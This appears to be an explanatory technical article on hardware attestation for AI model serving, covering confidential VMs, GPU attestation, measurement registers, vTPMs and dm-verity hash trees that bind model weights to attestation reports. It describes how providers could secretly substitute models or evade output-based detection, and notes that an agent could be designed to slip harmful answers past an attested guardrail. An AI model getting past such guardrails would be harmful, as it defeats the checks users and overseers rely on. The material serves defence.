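# Hardware attestation in AI model serving: what CPUs, GPUs and network cards can prove about the software, the model, memory protection and outputs

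## What is hardware attestation, and what can be asked of an AI server?

Hardware attestation lets a computer give a remote party evidence about what processor it has, what firmware and software it started, and which protections are on. A chip in the computer signs this evidence with a secret key that the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to extract. The signed statement is called an attestation report. Intel calls its version a quote.

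The method also applies outside AI. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) is the Internet Engineering Task Force's general description of the subject. Its examples include a bank that refuses to transact with a computer in an unknown state, and a manufacturer that hands over a machine-learning model only to a device that has passed a check. *Using Hardware-Enabled Security to Ensure 5G System Platform Integrity* (Kent, Grayeli and Sharma, 2026) applies the method to the servers of mobile phone networks. The word "attestation" also has a looser sense in AI governance. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses it for assurances about a model's fairness or robustness, which no chip can provide.

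### What a customer cannot see

A provider that sells access to a large language model through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text, could answer from a smaller model and bill the customer for the large one. It could also run a quantized copy, which stores the same weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. If the model runs on a cloud provider's virtual machine (a computer simulated in software, several of which can share one physical server), the cloud provider could also read the customer's prompt. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, states that a cloud provider ordinarily has unrestricted access to the memory of the virtual machines it hosts.

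There is some evidence for the first worry, at least among unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three popular resellers, which they call "shadow APIs". Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which tries to identify a model by its answers. On a set of medical exam questions, what the resellers sold as Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 37%, against 83.82% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching another model supports the suspicion of a swap but doesn't prove it.

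A customer may not be able to tell from the text alone whether an API is serving the advertised model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, frame this as a statistical test of whether P_spec(y|x), the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x, equals P_actual(y|x), the same probability at the API, for all prompts. They trained classifiers to tell four models from their quantized copies, but accuracy stayed near 50%, about the same as guessing. A provider can also evade detection by sending only some requests to a substitute model, or by recognising benchmark questions and answering those with the advertised model.

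Methods have improved since. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, scores each reply by how surprising it is under the claimed model and counts the outliers. With 200 requests, one in ten of them diverted to a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings, it detected no cases with one in ten requests diverted and only 7% with one in four. The auditor also needs a copy of the claimed model's weights, so most outsiders can't use the method on proprietary models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) could distinguish two providers of nominally the same model, but could not determine whether the difference came from precision or something else about the provider. Some cheating leaves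 no trace in the text. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives the example of a provider that overstates how many tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) it processed. Testing outputs also can't show who read the prompt.

### The parts of an attestation report

Attestation gets at these questions from the other side, by examining the machine. It needs only a few ingredients.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Anyone can recompute it, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different value. A measurement is a hash of a piece of software, firmware or configuration, recorded so it can go into an attestation report. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message and anyone with the matching public key can check.

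Trust in an attestation report depends on the hardware root of trust, the chip component that holds a built-in secret. Nothing beneath this component can produce evidence about it, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it. The manufacturer does this by signing a certificate for the chip's public key, usually through one or two intermediate certificates. This certificate chain ends in a root certificate that the manufacturer publishes.

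The checker supplies reference values and a nonce. Reference values are the measurements it accepts as correct, which a chip maker or software author publishes. A nonce is an unpredictable number, new for each check, that stops a cheat from reusing an old report.

Measurements usually build up in layers. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system kernel before starting it. The kernel could then measure an application. If one stage starts the next without measuring it, the report contains no evidence about anything from that point on.

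### One exchange, step by step

The party or program that checks a report is the verifier. A generic exchange runs like this:

1. The verifier sends the server a nonce as a challenge.
2. The server's hardware puts the nonce into a report along with the measurements, the processor model, the firmware version and the security settings, and signs the whole. Software on the server can add a public key of its own, keeping the private half in protected memory.
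3. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificate chain up to the manufacturer's root. If this fails, anyone could have written the report.
4. The verifier confirms that its own nonce came back and compares the contents with the reference values. Some values must match exactly. Others need only fall within a range or belong to an approved set.
5. Somebody acts on the result: a user sends a prompt, say, or the owner of a model releases a decryption key.

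Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, build a working example with an encrypted machine-learning model. A virtual machine on Microsoft's cloud creates a key pair and puts the public key in its quote. Intel's attestation service evaluates the quote and returns a token. The virtual machine forwards the token to a key broker, which checks it against a release policy and fetches the model's decryption key from a separate key store that applies its own policy. The broker then encrypts the decryption key so that only the holder of the private key can recover it. This process, called attested key release, automates the decision in step 5.

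The customer can encrypt the prompt to the public key in the report, so that only software holding the matching private key can read it. Without that key, and without a measurement of the code, a genuine report shows only that a genuine protected environment exists somewhere, as ANSSI points out. It does not show that the customer is talking to that environment.

The nonce proves that the chip signed after the challenge was sent, but not that the measurements are equally recent, since the machine may have recorded them at boot and stored them until asked. The state can also change immediately after signing. Birkholz and colleagues therefore call the dating "rough" and let each verifier set the maximum age of the state it will accept.

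### Four claims, and who wants them

For a server that runs an AI model, there are four things one would like such evidence to show.

| Claim | What it covers | Who wants it, and against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software | The inference server (the program that loads the model and answers requests) and everything beneath it in the virtual machine: drivers, kernel, boot firmware | Users and model owners, against a cloud operator who could alter the code; users also against the model owner |
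| Model digest | A short hash that identifies one exact set of weights and, where included, its configuration files | Users and auditors, against a provider who could serve a cheaper or altered model |
| Memory protection state | Whether encryption, isolation and debug locks are on for the memory that holds weights and prompts | Users for their prompts and model owners for their weights, against the cloud operator and its other customers |
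| Output path | Every route by which data can leave the machine, including responses, logs and other network traffic | Users, against copying of their prompts; model owners, against theft of the weights |

The parties described here come mostly from Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), which distinguishes the model owner, the user who supplies the data, and the service provider who runs the machines. The model owner and the user each want secrecy without having to trust anyone else. The service provider also wants the evidence, to assure both customers that it cannot see the model or the data. A fourth party is the auditor, who may be a regulator or a researcher who examined one set of weights and needs to know that the same set is in use now. Zhang and colleagues found 187 academic papers that used shadow APIs, and readers of those papers cannot tell whether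 the named model produced the results.

These interests conflict because the user wants to inspect everything that handles the prompt, while the owner of a proprietary model wants nobody to inspect the weights. A digest of the weights file eases the conflict, since two parties can compare digests without exchanging the file. This helps most when the weights are public, because the user can then compute the reference value independently. For a secret model, a matching digest shows only that the provider is using the same file as before, or the same file an auditor saw.

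No single claim is enough to protect a prompt. Approved software running outside protected memory exposes its data, including the prompt, to the hypervisor, the host program that manages virtual machines. Altered software can send the prompt out even if it runs inside protected memory.

The strength of the evidence depends on the attacker. The possible attackers ANSSI lists are another tenant on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or its supply chain. Chip makers exclude physical attacks from what they promise, and attestation assumes an honest manufacturer. ANSSI also judges the technology too weak against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted attacks, and advises users with that worry to find a provider they trust or run their own hardware. Bartock and colleagues are more hopeful. They hold that the technology can make data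 unreadable to the cloud provider if the platform is patched and attested. ANSSI's caution seems the better guide for customers who distrust their provider, since the provider may well have physical access to the machine.

### Which chips are in the machine

The central processor (CPU) runs the operating system and the inference server. Many server CPUs now offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to read or alter. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2022) defines "confidential computing" as protecting data during processing by using an attested, hardware-based TEE. An older type of TEE, Intel's SGX, protects part of a single program. AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA protect an entire virtual machine. A virtual machine run as a TEE is called a confidential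 VM, and its memory is encrypted with a key that the host does not hold. Existing software runs in it without modification, which matters for a program as large as an inference server.

An accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU), does the heavy arithmetic. Data leaves through a network card or a data processing unit (DPU), which is a network card that has its own processors and operating system and can filter the server's traffic. NVIDIA (2025) describes the "compute tray" of its large rack systems as a combination of CPU, GPU and networking devices. NVIDIA's network cards run their own firmware on embedded cores, and some of its devices contain a separate security engine.

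A CPU report alone covers too little, because the accelerator needs the weights and the prompt in unencrypted form to compute an answer. A report on the CPU and its confidential VM does not by itself show whether the accelerator is genuine, what firmware it runs, or whether its memory-dump feature is on. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two remedies. The accelerator can have its own TEE, as NVIDIA's H100 GPU does, with its own attestation and encrypted traffic to and from the CPU. Or the system can connect an accelerator without a TEE so that only the CPU's TEE can reach it. They call this second option "not airtight", because data crosses to the accelerator unencrypted.

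A GPU with its own TEE gives the verifier a second report to check. According to NVIDIA, GPU attestation establishes that the hardware is genuine, that it runs authentic NVIDIA firmware, and that it operates in a secure, isolated environment. NVIDIA does not list the model's identity among the things it establishes. Composite attestation means checking reports from several components as evidence about one machine, and it works only if the components are actually in the same machine.

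### Evidence about a state and proof of a computation

An attestation report describes a machine, so a customer who wants to know which model produced an answer has to infer it. The reasoning is that a genuine chip started a particular program, the program loads a particular model, and nobody interfered, so the answer came from that model. The server can strengthen this inference by signing each answer with the key from its report. The inference still fails if the program has a flaw, or if somebody has extracted the chip's secret and can forge reports.

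Cryptography offers assurance that doesn't depend on trusting any chip maker. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, write the property the customer wants as Output = Program(Input). To prove this cryptographically, the provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, such as a hash. With each answer, it then supplies a mathematical proof that those weights, applied to that prompt, give that output. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

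The obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. Allen and colleagues cite proving times of around a minute on high-end rented servers for small neural networks of some 18 million parameters. The largest language models have more than ten thousand times as many. By contrast, NVIDIA's confidential mode slowed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by under 7%, and a 70-billion-parameter one hardly at all. *IMMACULATE* still takes the proof-based approach, as a way to audit providers at low overhead. But these proofs can't replace hardware protection for private prompts, because the provider has to hold the prompt unencrypted to compute them.

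## Can a confidential VM prove which serving software is running?

A confidential VM can prove which software it started with if each start-up stage measured the next before running it. Many deployments measure little beyond the virtual firmware, the small program that starts a virtual machine, so their reports contain nothing about the inference server. Even complete measurements describe the code only as it was when loaded. They do not reveal a later break-in or a harmful feature in code the verifier had approved.

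### Who signs, and what the report contains

On AMD's SEV-SNP, the signer is the AMD Secure Processor, a separate unit on the CPU chip with its own firmware. The hypervisor must load the confidential VM through this firmware. Under AMD's specification, the firmware starts a running hash, adds each piece of data that the hypervisor places in the VM's initial memory, and finalizes the hash before the VM can execute. The final hash is called the launch measurement.

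The software inside the VM, called the guest, can request a report at any time. *SoK*, a survey of confidential VMs in public clouds (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), describes the two keys that can sign it. The VCEK comes from secrets unique to the chip. The VLEK comes from a seed that AMD holds for each cloud provider, so its signature ties the report to a provider rather than to one chip. Both keys also depend on the firmware version, and both certificate chains end in AMD's root key.

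Intel divides the same work between two programs (Intel, 2025). The TDX module, Intel's own software, runs in a protected mode of the processor and keeps the measurements. It produces a report with an authentication code that can be checked only on the same machine, because only that CPU can use the key. A quoting enclave, a small program protected by Intel's older SGX technology, therefore checks the code and produces the quote by signing the report's contents with a key whose certificate chain leads to Intel's root. On some platforms, a dedicated security engine and a special-purpose VM do this job instead of SGX.

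These fields matter most for the question of software:

| Content | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Initial contents of the VM | MEASUREMENT | MRTD |
| Software that starts later | No field | Four runtime registers, RTMR[0] to RTMR[3] |
| 64 bytes that the guest fills in | REPORT_DATA | REPORTDATA |
| Values that the host sets at launch | HOST_DATA | MRCONFIGID, MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG |
| Security settings, such as whether debugging is allowed | POLICY | ATTRIBUTES |
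| State of the chip's own firmware | Version numbers | Version numbers and a measurement of the TDX module |

A server puts its public key or the verifier's nonce, usually hashed, in the 64 guest-supplied bytes. Tinfoil, a company that serves AI models from confidential VMs, has its client software compare the key of the encrypted connection with the key in the attestation and send no prompt if they differ. The processor doesn't check what the guest writes, so a guest could fill the field with the name of a model it isn't running and the signature would still be valid. The signature proves only that the bytes came from the guest described in the rest of the report, so how far a verifier can trust them depends on the measured code that wrote them.

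A verifier can require the host-supplied HOST_DATA value to equal the hash of an approved configuration file, but the measured software still has to read that file and enforce it. AMD also lets the VM's owner provide an identity block, which contains the expected launch measurement and the owner's signature. The firmware compares the expected measurement with the actual one during launch and puts a hash of the owner's public key in later reports.

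### Measuring what starts later

The launch measurement is final before the guest runs its first instruction, and at that point the kernel is often still on disk. TDX has the runtime registers for this reason. They start at zero, and software in the VM can't set them to a value of its choice. It can only extend them:

new register = SHA-384(old register ‖ new digest)

The sign ‖ means that one string of bytes follows the other. SHA-384 is a standard hash function with a 48-byte output.

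In a toy version with two-digit numbers, the "hash" of a four-digit number is its remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00, the approved kernel has the digest 41, and the kernel's settings have the digest 27.

- Measuring the kernel gives 0041, with remainder 41. Measuring the settings then gives 4127, with remainder 53. The verifier expects 53.
- An altered kernel with the digest 42 leaves 42 in the register. The settings then give 4227, with remainder 56.
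- The approved items in the wrong order give 27, then 2741, with remainder 25.

With a hash this weak, an attacker could restore the original result. After the altered kernel's measurement, extending the register with 24 instead of 27 gives 4224, which again leaves a remainder of 53. No publicly known method can find such a value for SHA-384 in practice. Restarting the VM clears the register, but it also restarts the sequence of measurements.

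The final value doesn't reveal which items went into it, so the server also sends an event log, a list of everything it measured. The verifier recomputes the value from the log, checks that it matches the signed value, and then judges each entry. The verifier doesn't have to trust the log itself, because a false entry would produce a different value.

### From firmware to inference server

Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* describes what these fields cover on its TDX machines. MRTD covers the virtual firmware, RTMR[0] the firmware's configuration, RTMR[1] the boot loader, and RTMR[2] the kernel and its command line, which contains settings the kernel receives when it starts. RTMR[3] is for the customer's software to use, and it contains no record of the inference server unless somebody arranges for one.

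SEV-SNP has a single launch measurement. On Google's machines it covers the virtual firmware, the starting state of each virtual processor, and the structure but not the contents of a few special memory pages. It does not cover the kernel. Eisoldt and colleagues find this typical and describe a remedy called measured direct boot. The hypervisor hashes the kernel, its initial RAM disk (a temporary file system for starting up) and its command line, and writes the hashes into a table inside the firmware image, so the launch measurement covers them too. The firmware later hashes the real files and compares the results with the table. If a dishonest hypervisor swaps the kernel, the comparison fails unless the hypervisor also changes the table, which changes the launch measurement.

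The next component to verify is the root file system, which holds the operating system's programs. An ordinary disk changes constantly, so no fixed hash could describe it. Designers usually make the file system read-only and build a tree of hashes over its blocks, and the kernel checks each block against the tree when reading it. The hash at the top of the tree can go into the kernel command line, so that measuring the command line also covers the contents of the whole file system. Edgeless Systems' *Hardware attestation*, which documents version 1.4 of the confidential AI-serving product Continuum, describes a read-only, integrity-protected root file system, so that any change to the image changes the measurements.

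Most inference servers ship in containers, which come after that. Tinfoil lists the container images, the VM version and a commitment to the model in one configuration file, and puts the file's hash in the kernel command line. During boot, the VM checks the file against this hash before it starts any service. Phala's confidential-VM system, dstack, instead extends the fourth TDX register, RTMR[3], with a hash of the Docker Compose file, which specifies the containers to run. Either method fixes the inference server only if the file identifies each container image by its hash, because a label such as "latest" can later point to different software without any change to the file.

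Many deployments don't attest the serving software. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of attestation: the processor, the platform firmware, the guest kernel, and the remaining software up to the application. According to the paper, the most basic deployed attestations focus on the processor and firmware. A customer who checks such a report learns only that a genuine confidential VM started with known firmware.

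### Reports that a virtual TPM signs

Cloud providers often fill the gap above the firmware with a virtual TPM. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that keeps registers with the same kind of extend rule and signs their values. A virtual TPM, or vTPM, imitates this chip in software and gives each virtual machine its own copy. For a customer who wants to exclude the cloud provider, it matters a great deal who runs that software. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists the possible signers on its service:

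| Signer | Type | What the report covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google-managed vTPM | Software | Boot loader activity and kernel integrity |
| AMD Secure Processor | Hardware | Hardware and firmware environment |
| Intel TDX module | Hardware | Hardware and firmware environment; the runtime registers add the rest of the boot chain |

(The last row simplifies a little, since under Intel's specification the module produces the report and a quoting enclave or its replacement signs it.)

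On an AMD machine at Google, the evidence about the kernel comes from the vTPM, which is software that Google manages. Google Cloud labels the vTPM's measurements "software-attested". The first vTPM register also leaves out a hash of the complete firmware, because including it would make every routine firmware update disrupt verification. On an Intel machine, the processor's own report can cover the same boot stages.

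Microsoft's Azure cloud has a related problem, which affects Continuum because it relies on Azure's vTPM. According to Edgeless Systems, an outsider can independently calculate the vTPM's register values for the boot loader, kernel and command line, but not for the firmware, because the firmware is closed-source and Azure controls it. A customer can at best compare some of the firmware values with earlier ones. This detects changes but cannot show that the original firmware was trustworthy, and all the later measurements depend on that firmware.

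Eisoldt and colleagues describe another weakness, in how vTPMs store data. A vTPM typically keeps its permanent data in a file on the host, rather than inside a chip as a physical TPM does. Encrypting that file doesn't by itself stop someone from tampering with it or restoring an older copy. They conclude that all the major cloud providers they examined keep control over critical parts of the software that customers have to trust, which contradicts the claim that confidential computing excludes the provider.

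A better arrangement is to run the vTPM inside the confidential VM, at the highest of the four privilege levels that SEV-SNP can provide. Neither the host nor the guest's operating system can reach it there. If the launch measurement covers the vTPM's code and the 64-byte field contains the vTPM's public key, the customer can trace its signatures back to AMD. The customer still needs to know what that code does, which again requires source code that someone can inspect.

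How much this matters depends on whom the customer distrusts. Suppose a user suspects that an AI company has swapped the inference server, but trusts Google, which rents the company its machines. A report from Google's vTPM is good enough evidence for that user about the software it measures, but it is poor evidence for a user who distrusts Google itself.

### Connecting a hash to source code

A verifier who receives a correct 48-byte measurement knows only that the software matches some reference value. Someone still has to connect that value to code that people can read. There are three common ways to do this, and they work best together.

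With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file, so an outsider can calculate the expected measurement without relying on the publisher. Most builds aren't reproducible, because they include timestamps or fetch the newest version of a component at the time. With a signed release, the publisher or an automated build service signs a statement that a certain version of the source produced a certain measurement. This is weaker, because the verifier has to trust the signer. A transparency log is a public list that allows entries to be added but not removed. If clients accept only measurements in the log, a publisher can't secretly serve one customer a special version.

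Tinfoil's procedure uses all three. It fixes the exact version of every input so that the VM image is reproducible. When the company tags a release, an automated GitHub workflow builds the image, calculates the expected measurements and signs them with a certificate issued to that workflow. The signed record goes into the public log of Sigstore, a service for signing software. Tinfoil's client fetches the record and the attestation report separately, checks both chains of signatures, and compares the measurements. The company also runs proxies that cache this material to save time. The client checks everything they deliver, so a proxy can't forge evidence, although it can withhold it.

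Users of Tinfoil's model API directly verify only one machine, a router that runs in its own confidential VM. The router verifies the VM that runs the model, and forwards requests only if that VM's measurement matches the latest release in the model's code repository. The list that links models to repositories is part of the router's program, so the router's measurement covers it.

These checks establish that the running code is a published release, but not that anybody has read it. If Tinfoil published a release with a back door, the automated comparison would still succeed, and users would be protected only if an outsider noticed the change in the source. The log deters this kind of cheating by making it public, but doesn't prevent it. A proprietary inference server is harder to check because outsiders can't read its source and must rely on the publisher or on an auditor with access.

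### What can change after launch

A launch measurement stays the same for the life of the VM. If an attacker sends the inference server a malformed request that exploits a bug and lets them run commands, every later report will still have the same launch measurement and a valid signature. The TDX runtime registers don't solve this, because software inside the VM decides when to extend them, and an intruder has no reason to record the intrusion.

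Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can hash programs as they start. According to Edgeless Systems, the resulting register value is not constant, so the verifier can't compare it with a fixed value and needs a policy for evaluating the event log instead. An attack that stays within a running program's memory would not appear in the log.

Some intrusions don't require a bug. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises containers. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) observes that a Kubernetes administrator can use an ordinary management command to open a session inside a confidential VM as its root user. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the session runs inside the encrypted VM.

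Their system, EnclaveX, uses attested key release but checks the application as well as the VM:

1. The user writes a policy with the acceptable measurements and sends it to an attestation service, which runs in its own TEE and which the user attests first.
2. The confidential VM boots. Its measurements cover the firmware, the kernel and an added kernel module.
3. The VM and its GPU send their reports to the attestation service, which issues a signing key to the kernel module.
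4. The module measures the AI application and signs the result.
5. The service compares this with the policy and releases the decryption keys to the application.

An administrator who then opens a session in the VM doesn't receive the keys. EnclaveX also disables memory dumps in the guest kernel, so the administrator can't use one to copy the keys from the application's memory.

The additional attestation takes little time. Over 100 runs, attesting an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H200 GPU took 1.1611 seconds on average, and the application step added 0.0147 seconds, or about 1.27%. The experiment was quite artificial, though. The application did nothing except exit. The VM and the service that checked its reports shared one machine, which removed network delays, and the researchers installed the signing key by hand. Because the Intel hardware was a pre-production model, they skipped the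 step that verifies the quote. They also skipped GPU measurements that their software didn't recognise. The time for the application step varied widely, with a standard deviation ten times its mean. The result is good evidence that the extra step adds little time, but it doesn't show that the full chain works on production machines.

EnclaveX added no measurable delay to answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the confidential VM and GPU mode that it runs on had a throughput overhead of 35% to 63% compared with an unprotected machine. The prompts and answers in this test were only 128 tokens long, so encrypted transfers between CPU and GPU took up a large share of the time. The overhead shrank as the server handled more requests at once.

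The speed came with weaker security, because in these tests EnclaveX relied on the protection of the VM as a whole and did not encrypt the application's memory separately. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel could probably still read the keys. Measuring the application also provides evidence from when the program starts, rather than only from when the VM boots, but the program's hash stays the same if a malicious request hijacks it later.

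Thijsman and colleagues try to restrict what can happen after launch. In their 2cVM design, several parties who distrust one another run code in the same confidential VM, each in its own software sandbox. A manifest lists the parts, the channels through which they may exchange data, and the permitted outputs. The VM locks the manifest and the attestation evidence includes it, so each party can check the rules before handing over any data. A prototype on SEV-SNP ran some workloads at almost full speed and others at about half speed. If the sandbox is secure, the design can guarantee limits on future behaviour, which a launch measurement alone cannot do.

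### When the approved code is the problem

Attestation can also succeed and still mislead users. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with guardrails, programs that check an AI agent's inputs and answers for unsafe or false content. A developer may advertise a guardrail but not run it, and users can't inspect the agent to find out because its instructions are a trade secret.

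The solution places an open-source wrapper program, which contains the guardrail, in a TEE. The hardware platform measures the wrapper. The developer's private agent then loads without being measured, and all its inputs and outputs pass through the wrapper. Each answer comes with a signed attestation that includes the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the request and answer, so the user can check that the answer passed through this guardrail. The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so the user has to trust Amazon's hypervisor to measure the code correctly.

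The check caught all 10 simulated attempts to cheat with altered guardrail code, all 100 with a corrupted attestation, and all 100 with an altered answer. Running the guardrail and the agent in the TEE took 25% to 38% longer than running them outside it, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The TEE machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one that could run the same agent, mainly because the entire environment has to fit in memory.

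Jin and colleagues warn against presenting any of this as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, the guardrail they tested for unsafe content, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. A malicious developer can study the open-source guardrail and design an agent that gets harmful answers past it. A bug in the wrapper might also let the unmeasured agent run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail. To make this harder, they suggest accepting only text prompts from the developer, not executable code.

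In their experiments, the agent's language model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard itself both ran outside the TEE, behind commercial APIs. The attestation showed that the wrapper sent its requests to those services, but not which model answered them. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust the services.

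## How can the evidence cover the model's weights?

An ordinary launch measurement doesn't cover the model's weights, because the inference server reads them from a disk after the confidential VM has started. A GPU's report doesn't cover them either. A provider could therefore start the approved software, pass the launch check, and attach a disk containing a cheaper model.

Putting the weights inside the VM image would close this gap, since a measurement of the image would then cover them. Tinfoil (2026) decided against that because most of the image is the same for every model, and the company wanted to maintain one image and use it with different models. When the weights stay separate, the evidence about them can come from the measured kernel, which checks every disk read against a hash, or from a measured program that hashes the weights as it loads them. A model's owner can also encrypt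 the weights and release the key only to a machine that has passed attestation, although this does more to prevent theft than to show users which model they are getting.

### A hash tree over the weights

The simplest model digest is one hash of the whole weights file. But the host controls the disk, so it could supply the right bytes while the VM computes the hash and different bytes when the server loads the model. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, like the one that protects a read-only root file system, avoids this problem because the kernel checks each block as it reads it. Linux does this with dm-verity, which Tinfoil's tool Modelwrap applies to model weights.

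Take a model of 140 GB, divided into blocks of 4,096 bytes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so one block of the tree has room for 128 hashes. Each level of the tree contains the hashes of the blocks in the level below:

| Level | Contents | Number of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The weights | 34,179,688 |
| 1 | Hashes of the data blocks | 267,029 |
| 2 | Hashes of the level 1 blocks | 2,087 |
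| 3 | Hashes of the level 2 blocks | 17 |
| 4 | Hashes of the level 3 blocks | 1 |

The root hash is the hash of the single block at level 4. The four levels together take up about 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the size of the weights, which agrees with the overhead Tinfoil measured. Four levels are enough for any model up to about 1.1 TB.

To check a data block, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with the entry at level 1. It then hashes that level 1 block and compares the result with level 2, and so on up to the root. Someone who wanted to change a single weight on the disk without being detected would also have to change the hash of its data block at level 1, then the hash of that level 1 block at level 2, and finally the root hash, which the VM doesn't take from the disk. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page, a read fails if the hashes don't agree all the way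 up. The inference server then gets an error instead of the altered data.

The root hash still has to get into the attestation report. The whole procedure runs like this:

1. Modelwrap downloads one fixed version of a model from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish open weights. It packs the files into a read-only disk image, builds the tree and outputs the root hash.
2. The operator writes the root hash into Tinfoil's configuration file, which the launch measurement covers through the kernel command line.
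3. At boot, the VM checks this file, attaches the disk using the root hash from it, and only then starts the inference server.
4. While the server loads the model, the kernel checks every block that it reads.

The processor computes the launch measurement before any weights load, but the measurement already depends on the root hash. The measured kernel then rejects any data from that disk that doesn't match the hash. The inference server needs no modification, so Tinfoil can run standard vLLM, which is widely used and open source.

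A correct root hash helps only if the kernel enforces it. The Linux kernel documentation lists an option that logs corrupted blocks but still delivers them. Another option checks each block only the first time it is read, which saves work on slow devices but misses tampering while the machine is running. A verifier therefore has to confirm from the measured code or settings that both options are off. The disk image also has a header with details such as the block size, which the kernel doesn't check. In a version of Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026) released in July, the VM ignores this header and takes the details from the program and the attested configuration.

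If the weights are public, anyone can run Modelwrap on the same Hugging Face version and compare root hashes. Tinfoil's *Model weights* explains that the root hash depends only on that version and on a numbered packing format, which fixes how the files are laid out on the disk. A match is very strong evidence that the files are identical. A mismatch doesn't prove that the weights differ, because the tool mixes the model's name and version into every hash, so the same weights under another name give a different root hash.

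The published timings are Tinfoil's own. Packing took 5 seconds for a 549 MB model, about 4 minutes for a 183 GB model and about 13 minutes for a 554 GB model, and the operator does it once per version. Loading a model from a fast solid-state disk, with nothing already in memory, took about 80% longer with the checks on. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, dm-verity has nothing left to check and the model answers at full speed. The slower start would matter little to an operator whose servers run for weeks, but more to one who starts new machines whenever demand rises.

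A publisher could instead sign the model files, and the server could check the signature after downloading them. Tinfoil objects that a malicious hypervisor can alter the disk after the check. The objection is much weaker if the VM copies the files into its encrypted memory, checks them there, and loads the model from that copy. But the signature mainly shows who published the files, so a user who wants to know that the server is running a particular version still needs that version's hash.

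### Hashing the weights as they load

With dm-verity, the operator has to commit to the weights before the VM boots. Alternatively, a measured program can hash whatever weights it loads and report the digest. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes this for an open-source inference server with secret weights. The server puts the digest in a runtime register, in the log of Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, or in the 64-byte field that the guest fills in. Like anything else the guest reports, the digest is only as trustworthy as the measured code, but here anyone can read that code to check whether it hashes the weights correctly.

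On Intel machines, the natural place to record a digest of the weights is RTMR[3], which zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* describes as suitable for recording specific data or events. Since version 6.16, the Linux kernel has let a program extend this register by writing exactly 48 bytes to a special file (Linux kernel documentation, 2025). A SHA-256 digest has only 32 bytes, so the program has to use SHA-384 or convert the digest in some agreed way. SEV-SNP has no runtime registers, so the digest has to go in the guest-supplied field or a virtual TPM.

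Two mistakes in the program would make the digest worthless. The program might hash the file on disk and then read the file again to load it, which lets the host swap the contents in between. It might also record one model and later load another without recording it. The register would be valid in both cases, so a code reviewer needs to check specifically for these mistakes.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a program that compares the digests itself instead of leaving this to the verifier. The attested container image includes the expected digests, and a loader checks the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) against them before vLLM can load the model. If a file doesn't match, the service doesn't start.

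The most detailed measurements of what hashing costs come from Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*. Their system produces evidence about an operation on a model, such as answering a prompt, and runs on an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU:

1. Somebody requests an operation and supplies a challenge, along with any inputs.
2. The confidential VM reads the inputs and the model into its protected memory and hashes them there.
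3. It runs the operation on the CPU and GPU, then hashes the outputs.
4. It binds the name of the operation, the challenge and all the hashes to the guest-supplied field of the TDX report. The evidence also includes an attestation token from the GPU.
5. The machine returns the signed quote, which any number of people can check later without contacting it.

For a single answer, the hashes cover the prompt, the model, the tokenizer and the response. Answering with these measurements took 43.3 seconds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model of 15 GB, compared with 14.5 seconds on the same protected machine without them. Hashing took 27.2 of the 43.3 seconds, and producing the CPU and GPU attestations took less than one. At the same rate, hashing a 140 GB model would take a little over four minutes, which is too long to wait for each answer.

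The extra time is much easier to accept when the server spreads it over many answers. In a simulated session of 50 prompts, the total time rose from 227 to 256 seconds, or about 13%. (The paper gives 11% because it divides the extra time by the new total.) *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) goes further and hashes the weights once at startup, then reuses the digest for every answer. It also signs later statements with a key that the hardware has already attested, because requesting a new hardware report each time would be slow. Hashing once is sound only if nobody can change the weights in memory afterwards.

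### Connecting a digest to a test result

A digest identifies a set of weights but does not show how the model behaves. A regulator might want to know that the model in use is the one that passed a safety test, or a legitimate quantized copy of it.

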